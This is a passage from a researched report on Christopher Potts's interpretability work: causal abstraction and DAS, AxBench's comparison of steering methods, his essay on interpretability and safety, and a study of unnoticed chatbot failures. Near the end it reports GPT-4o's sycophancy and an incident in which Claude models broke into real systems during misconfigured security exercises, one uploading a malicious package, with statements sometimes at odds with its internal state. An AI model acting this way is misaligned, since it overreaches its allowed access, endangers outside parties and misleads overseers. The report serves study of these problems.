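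DAS also found a perfect match in BERT for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But further analysis split this variable almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. At that point, BERT had the information needed to work out the relation, but not the relation itself. The equality variables did not split this way. The entailment result is a warning about IIA, since a perfect score did not settle what BERT was storing.

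In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues moved to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They extended DAS so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. Alpaca's task was to say "yes" only if an amount fell within a given price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four causal models that would each solve the task perfectly.

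| Proposed model | Variable tested | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range, for measuring the amount's distance from it | 70% |
| Whole range | The range as a single unit | 72% |

Random rotations gave about 50% for the models that check bounds and 60% for the others, so the evidence clearly favours bound-checking. The alignment for the lower bound also worked on a new price range without retraining. The alignment for both bounds still worked when irrelevant text came before the question, and when the instructions asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

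These transfer tests mattered because a large network contains so many possible directions that a search can find some that work by accident. When the team ran DAS on an untrained network with random parameters, DAS found alignments with up to 69% IIA, but their IIA fell to 0% on every transfer test.

The mature theory is in "Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025), a journal article by Geiger, Potts, Icard and eight others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate its central condition:

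τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simple model and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the simple model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the simple model. The condition requires that intervening on the network and translating the result give the same state as translating the intervention and running the simple model with it. The theory covers interventions that change how a variable depends on others as well as those that fix its value. DAS needs this because it replaces some rotated coordinates and leaves the rest to depend on the original input.

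### Objections and replies

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods like DAS can produce an "interpretability illusion". A toy network shows the problem. The input x is either −1 or 1. Neuron A copies x but does not affect the output. Neuron B is 0 for both inputs. Neuron C also copies x, and the output is 2B + C, which normally equals x.

When x = −1, swapping in the activations from x = 1 only along the diagonal between A and B changes (A, B) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1. We would expect this result if the diagonal stored x, but the network actually relies on C.

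Wu, Geiger, Potts and others replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion is too broad. Some directions in a network's activations have no effect on later layers, and a genuine variable can overlap with them, so even intuitive explanations can count as illusions under his definition. The reply is convincing about the definition, but the toy network is still misleading, and you couldn't tell that from a high IIA alone.

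The swap also gives neuron B a value that it never has in normal use. Potts worked on this problem with Satchel Grant and two others in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They distinguish harmless cases, where later layers ignore the unnatural part of the activations, from pernicious ones, where that part triggers behaviour that doesn't occur in the network's normal operation. They penalise interventions that move activations too far from natural ones, which makes misleading results less likely but can't rule them out.

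Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more general difficulty in 2025 by proving that if researchers may use any reversible function to translate activations into variables, any network can count as implementing any algorithm. Allowing only rotations would block this result but also exclude real structure. Róbert Csordás, Potts and colleagues had found in 2024 that some recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues suggest choosing the translation by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. This is a sensible standard, which the Alpaca transfer tests illustrate, but it gives no fixed rule for which functions to allow.

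Even fairly simple translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested language models for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, they found an apparent gender variable in the model Pythia-1b, and swapping it changed the verb. The method had connected a direction that separates "man" from "woman" with an unrelated one that controls verbs.

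Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one to the tens column. The researchers found an apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1, and swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the variable's two coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently did not need them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Ordinary DAS, which uses only rotations, did not find the carry variable, so the experiments count mainly against more flexible versions. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce the same error under stricter conditions.

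The other open question is whether IIA is the right score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey model and a computer processor. They also tested which measures would reject deliberately wrong explanations. Only causal measures reliably separated good explanations from bad ones. But IIA detected only two of six subtle errors in controlled tests, partly because it checks only the final output and does not disturb the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out. Their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error, checks more than the final output and does disturb those parts, and it caught all six errors. The results support causal abstraction as a theory but show that its usual score is too lenient.

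An average can also hide where an explanation fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues, including Icard and Geiger, trained GPT-2 on the formula "(a and b) or c". One location seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, they found that the location looked right mainly when "a and b" was false, because the answer then depends only on c. This showed that the explanation was missing the variable "a and b", and repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the formula.

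*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several explanations of one network can pass the same causal tests. The Alpaca team had acknowledged that its explanation might not be the only one.

### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

DAS requires a hypothesis to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns without labels. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each number represents how active one feature is. Another language model usually labels each feature afterwards, based on texts that activate it. If a feature seems to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can add its direction to the activations to make the model talk about the bridge, which is called steering.

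In the talk, Geiger grants that SAEs might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but argues that they are the wrong tool for a concept researchers can already describe. The examples needed to recognise the right feature could instead be used to train a better one directly. Geiger also objects that SAEs learn only from a network's ordinary activations, never from interventions.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), with Potts as senior author, ran SAEs and competing methods on the same tests. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Google's public SAEs for them. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from a list of labels for SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and each concept's training set had 144 examples, half of which contained the concept.

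The detection task was to decide whether a text contained the concept. The test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

To test steering, the team used each method to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one lowers it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a response that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction gets 0. The team used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it.

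| Method | How it works | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetunes a small adjustment to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
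| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, reselected | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction for classification | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Full finetuning scored 0.676 on steering, but the team tested it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. Prompting steered best on average, and its lead was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. Difference in means is one of the simplest methods that work on activations at a single layer, yet it beat the SAEs on both tasks.

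The new method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), learns one direction for each concept. The more strongly a text's activations point in that direction, the higher its detection score. During training, the method also adds the direction to the activations and adjusts the direction to make responses containing the concept more likely. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on one layer of the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one.

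The most interesting comparison is between the two SAE rows, where choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe also had excellent detection and almost no control. These results illustrate an old problem: finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, so a direction that reliably indicates a concept may do little to produce it.

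AxBench is strong evidence that the SAEs available in early 2025, with their automatic labels, were a poor way to control a model when the user already knew the target concept. It is much weaker evidence about SAEs as tools for discovery, which it did not test. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result, since many describe single words and miss broader ideas. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on its base version rather than its instruction-tuned one. However, the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have given the SAEs an advantage. Detection was a fairly easy test, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

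Later work shows that SAE steering depends heavily on which features are chosen. "SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" (2025), by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled data.

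Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of AxBench. Their method uses supervision to select and relabel features, and it brings SAEs close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. This large improvement shows that the original test underestimated what the SAE dictionaries contained. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and a method that needs supervision loses some of the appeal of learning without labels.

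Potts's group has continued to work on both approaches. "Improved Representation Steering for Language Models" (2025) introduced a better way to train steering directions, which narrowed the gap with prompting. Potts also lists "Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing" (2026), written with Nathan Hu, Jake Ward and Icard, in *Papers*. Like SAEs, transcoders use a few active features from a large dictionary, but they learn to compute a layer's output from its input, while an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives.

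## His views on interpretability and AI safety, and his current work

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised a meeting on the next five years of interpretability research. They invited participants to write short discussion papers, and Potts posted his before the meeting as *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He thought the field was at an awkward moment, because technical progress was fast but many colleagues in other areas of AI were sceptical or dismissive.

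Potts is wary of dismissing any research area because he has watched neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning each go from unfashionable to central. This is a reason for patience, but it is weak evidence about interpretability itself, since many other unfashionable ideas stayed unfashionable. In most of the essay, he answers the sceptics claim by claim.

### Whether understanding is possible and useful

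Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He is replying to some sceptics who think nobody will ever understand the best neural networks in a meaningful way, either because performance and interpretability conflict or because a faithful explanation must grow with the system until it is too complicated to be useful.

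Potts is right about access, since researchers can read and change every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal. But people design only a network's architecture and training, and the training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Access also doesn't resolve the worry about complexity, because a full list of those numbers would be perfectly faithful without helping anyone understand the network. Potts's own work on causal abstraction suggests a better reply, that a simple model can correctly predict the effects of certain interventions while leaving out everything else. It is still an open question whether such models exist for the behaviour people most want explained, and Potts offers only optimism that they do.

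Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott are much less hopeful than Potts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they write that years of work on reverse-engineering networks have failed to give insight into AI behaviour. They blame the assumption that complex systems break down into simple mechanisms. Potts also allows that current approaches may not work, but he treats that as a reason to look for new ones.

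Potts disagrees with another group of sceptics, who accept that understanding is possible but think it is overrated. They say AI is a branch of engineering, and engineers go by results. A milder version of the argument is that theory takes too much effort at this early stage, when messy trial and error is easier. Potts thinks working without theory is like studying epidemics without genetics, or designing tall buildings without a theory of how wind acts on them.

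The comparison is a good argument against rejecting theory altogether, but a weaker one against the milder view, because genetics had to mature before epidemiologists could use it, and steam engines ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Potts concedes that caution about over-investing may be reasonable. He also thinks interpretability researchers could make a better case for themselves by studying problems that matter instead of toy examples.

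Potts spends little time on the claim that interpretability is by definition only analysis, so that any improvement based on it belongs to another field. He is right to set this aside, because it is a dispute about a word. His group's representation finetuning came out of interpretability research, and calling it engineering would not make it less useful.

### Whether interpretability has improved models

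The more serious complaint is that interpretability has contributed little to the recent progress in AI. Potts first answers with examples:

- In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus traced a network's features back to the parts of an image that activated them. This exposed faults in a leading image classifier, and they built a better one.
- Researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow again. Designers of a rival type of network, the state space model, used the discovery to improve theirs.
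- Some image models were using dull patches of the picture as scratch space. Giving them spare "register" tokens for the purpose made them work better.
- Causal abstraction led to better methods of steering.

He then argues, much more broadly, that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He cites the long study of attention (the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another), which led to several fundamental improvements. He admits that much of this analysis was informal and relied on intuition, but he still counts it as interpretability.

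A stricter test, from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), is whether a finding led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier passes, and Orgad and colleagues include representation finetuning among their successful examples. But they say such cases are a small fraction of the literature. They cite a 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and others, which found that researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

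Potts's examples show that interpretability sometimes improves models. His broader argument, that nobody who builds networks can do without interpretability, succeeds only because he counts every careful look at a network as interpretability. The sceptics were asking about specialised methods such as circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, and informal studies of attention provide very little evidence about whether those methods are worth the money.

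The same problem affects his reply to the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argued that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. Some sceptics infer that improvements based on interpretability won't last. Potts denies that these improvements have to build in human knowledge, citing how language models keep track of word order. Early models used a separate code for each position in the text. Researchers studied what the models had learned, saw limits in this scheme that more computing power alone would not have fixed, and found other schemes that could handle far longer texts.

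This is a good example of analysis and scale working together, though Potts calls it interpretability "in a broad sense". His group's AxBench results fit his view less well, because prompting outperformed the interpretability methods at steering by a wider margin on the larger model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the pattern we would expect from Sutton's argument.

### Whether it helps with safety

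Potts largely agrees with the last item he discusses, which he calls his "hardest-hitting item." He hopes interpretability will make AI safer in the long run, but in 2025 he felt it had not come close to doing so. The safety gains so far seemed to him to come mostly from testing how models behave, adjusting their training by rule of thumb, and designing the surrounding software well.

His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. People noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one traced the sycophancy to a circuit or particular activations, and no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning. Potts says that if interpretability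 had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it belonged together with safety.

This is hard to reconcile with his argument about improvements, which counted informal analysis as interpretability. Here, informal analysis found the causes, yet he still says he has no success story. If he keeps the broad definition, GPT-4o is a success for interpretability, but if he adopts the narrow one, he loses much of his case on improvements. The narrow definition seems better for both questions because the specialised methods are what need defending, and it leaves his list of examples intact.

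Potts then asks what he would do if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk of a particular model in a particular use. He would pay for a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing, in which large, varied teams of people and AI systems probe the model for weaknesses, and he would base his main risk assessments on the results. This approach is attractive because testers can observe what a model does in the intended setting without first knowing how it works. Anyone relying on an internal explanation must also show that it predicts behaviour in that setting, and even a perfect score on interchange interventions did not settle what BERT was storing.

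He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability. In the near term, analysing activations could support the behavioural tests. Later it might have to do more, because he expects the tests to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release tests had missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is some evidence that he is right to worry. "Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors", a 2025 paper on which he was the senior author, gives an idea of what interpretability might achieve. Features with a causal role in a model's answers were better than features chosen without regard to causation at predicting whether the model would be right on unfamiliar kinds of input. The tasks were ordinary, such as recalling facts and following instructions, so judging dangerous behaviour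 is still a large step away.

Others consider interpretability much more central to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Orgad and colleagues accept that developers still align models by finetuning and choosing data, but argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. This is a strong argument about the limits of behavioural evidence, since two models with different aims could behave identically in every test. But it does not show that interpretability can provide the missing evidence. Several explanations of one network can pass the same causal tests, and the same could be true of explanations that mention goals.

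Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a position between these in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). His team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work that it can check on today's models, using measurable tasks tied to safety goals. He cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Potts would presumably approve of the concrete goal and the simple method. But Nanda wants to direct the work towards safety, whereas Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

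Potts gives little argument for this advice, which comes at the end of the essay alongside calls for deeper theory, rich analyses of things people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. He wants to meet less scepticism and recruit more of his colleagues, and researchers who present the field mainly as safety research encourage people to judge it by its weakest results. He also values what interpretability can do for linguistics and cognitive science. With Sasha Boguraev and Kyle Mahowald, for example, he used interchange interventions to show that language models process English questions and relative clauses in similar ways, as most linguistic theories would suggest. The advice makes sense for the field's reputation, but it is in tension with his own plan, because if behavioural tests will eventually fail, some researchers have to be working on the safety problems well before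 then.

### How the judgement held up in 2026

By 2026, safety assessments included some analysis of models' internals, but it usually played a small part. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes "exploratory" interpretability work among many other items, most of them about behaviour, training or capabilities. The company's August report gives interpretability a larger role in principle, because it defines the problem partly in terms of what happens inside the model. It describes a misaligned computation as one that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it, perhaps with the help of interpretability tools "that may not currently exist" (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

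The best test came in September 2026, when Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured them. The investigators mainly read the models' actions and explanations, but they also reran the models from chosen points with altered evidence to see whether they would act differently. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of its activations "weakly suggested" that its statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

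This mostly bears out what Potts wrote a year earlier. Behavioural experiments produced the main findings, that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and the internal evidence added a hint. But behavioural testing had limits too, because Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. And the hint concerned what the model privately took to be true, which behaviour alone may never settle. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's analysis of activations in a 2025 safety audit of Claude among the concrete, validated uses of interpretability, which is closer to the success story Potts had found missing.

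In July 2026 Potts argued that safety should depend less on models' written reasoning and more on better tools for studying their internal states.

### Bigspin AI and invisible failures

Potts now divides his time between Stanford, where he is a professor, and Bigspin AI, a company he co-founded (TWIML AI Podcast, *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?*, September 2026). In its *llms.txt* from April 2026, the company says it offers product teams a way of "detecting conversation failures that standard monitoring misses".

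Potts lists 16 posts on the company's blog between August 2025 and August 2026, some with his colleague Moritz Sudhof. Several promote prompt optimisers, the kind of tool he helped build in DSPy. Two from June 2026 are about "tokenflation", the possibility that AI systems are using more and more tokens without a matching gain in value. He has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need better ways to evaluate and improve their AI products, so these posts are weaker evidence than his academic papers. The essay on interpretability appeared on his personal blog instead.

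The company's main published study is closer to the behavioural side of his 2025 advice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof looked for conversations where something went wrong but the user gave no sign of it. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access in return for sharing their anonymised chats. They sorted the failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several.

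| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask |
| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving similar answers despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
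| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user corrects a mistake, but only in part |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet for no clear reason |

In the first version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 168,563 English conversations for quality and for 28 signals, such as a user's correction or an AI contradicting itself. Potts and Sudhof each checked 100 transcripts against the labels. The AI had failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 conversations, or 18%. Only 6,582 of those contained an open sign of failure, such as a complaint. The other 78% of failures were invisible. For a revised version, several AI annotators labelled 100,000 conversations under a new procedure, and the invisible share was 79%.

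That figure should be read with care, because in nearly two thirds of the original sample the user sent only one message. Someone who never writes again has no chance to complain, so almost any failure in such a conversation will look invisible. In longer conversations the revised figure drops to 50%, which is still high but is a fairer estimate of how often users let a failure pass when they could have objected. Some of the silent users may also have noticed the problem and gone elsewhere.

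Other results depend heavily on the method. Drift was the most common type of failure in the first version, and the walkaway was the most common in the revised one. Annotators agreed well on walkaways when they worked from the signal labels, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa was 0.16 when they had only the transcript. The revised procedure found failures in 41.7% of a sample of 2,000 single-message exchanges, compared with 18% originally, although the samples differ. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that many failures go unremarked than it does about how often or in what ways AI systems fail.

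Potts and Sudhof also asked whether better models would solve the problem. They first had Claude Opus review 1,044 of the failures. It attributed 91% at least partly to how the AI and the user interacted. The most common problem was that the AI answered instead of asking what the user meant. They estimated that 94% of these failures would persist with a more capable model.

The revised version replaced this estimate with a direct test, which gave a quite different result. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the same 2,000 opening messages, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most failures were still invisible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without seeking clarification about half as often as the original models, but it gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%.

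Even this improvement may be overstated. In the original study, the annotator was far more capable than the models it judged, which Potts and Sudhof considered an advantage. In the new test, Opus 4.6 judged itself and models of similar ability, so it may have missed mistakes that it would also have made. The test also covered only single replies, so it could reveal little about drift or death spirals. Potts and Sudhof's central finding, that ordinary monitoring misses most failures, is also the sales argument for Bigspin's product, so it matters that they have released their code and data.
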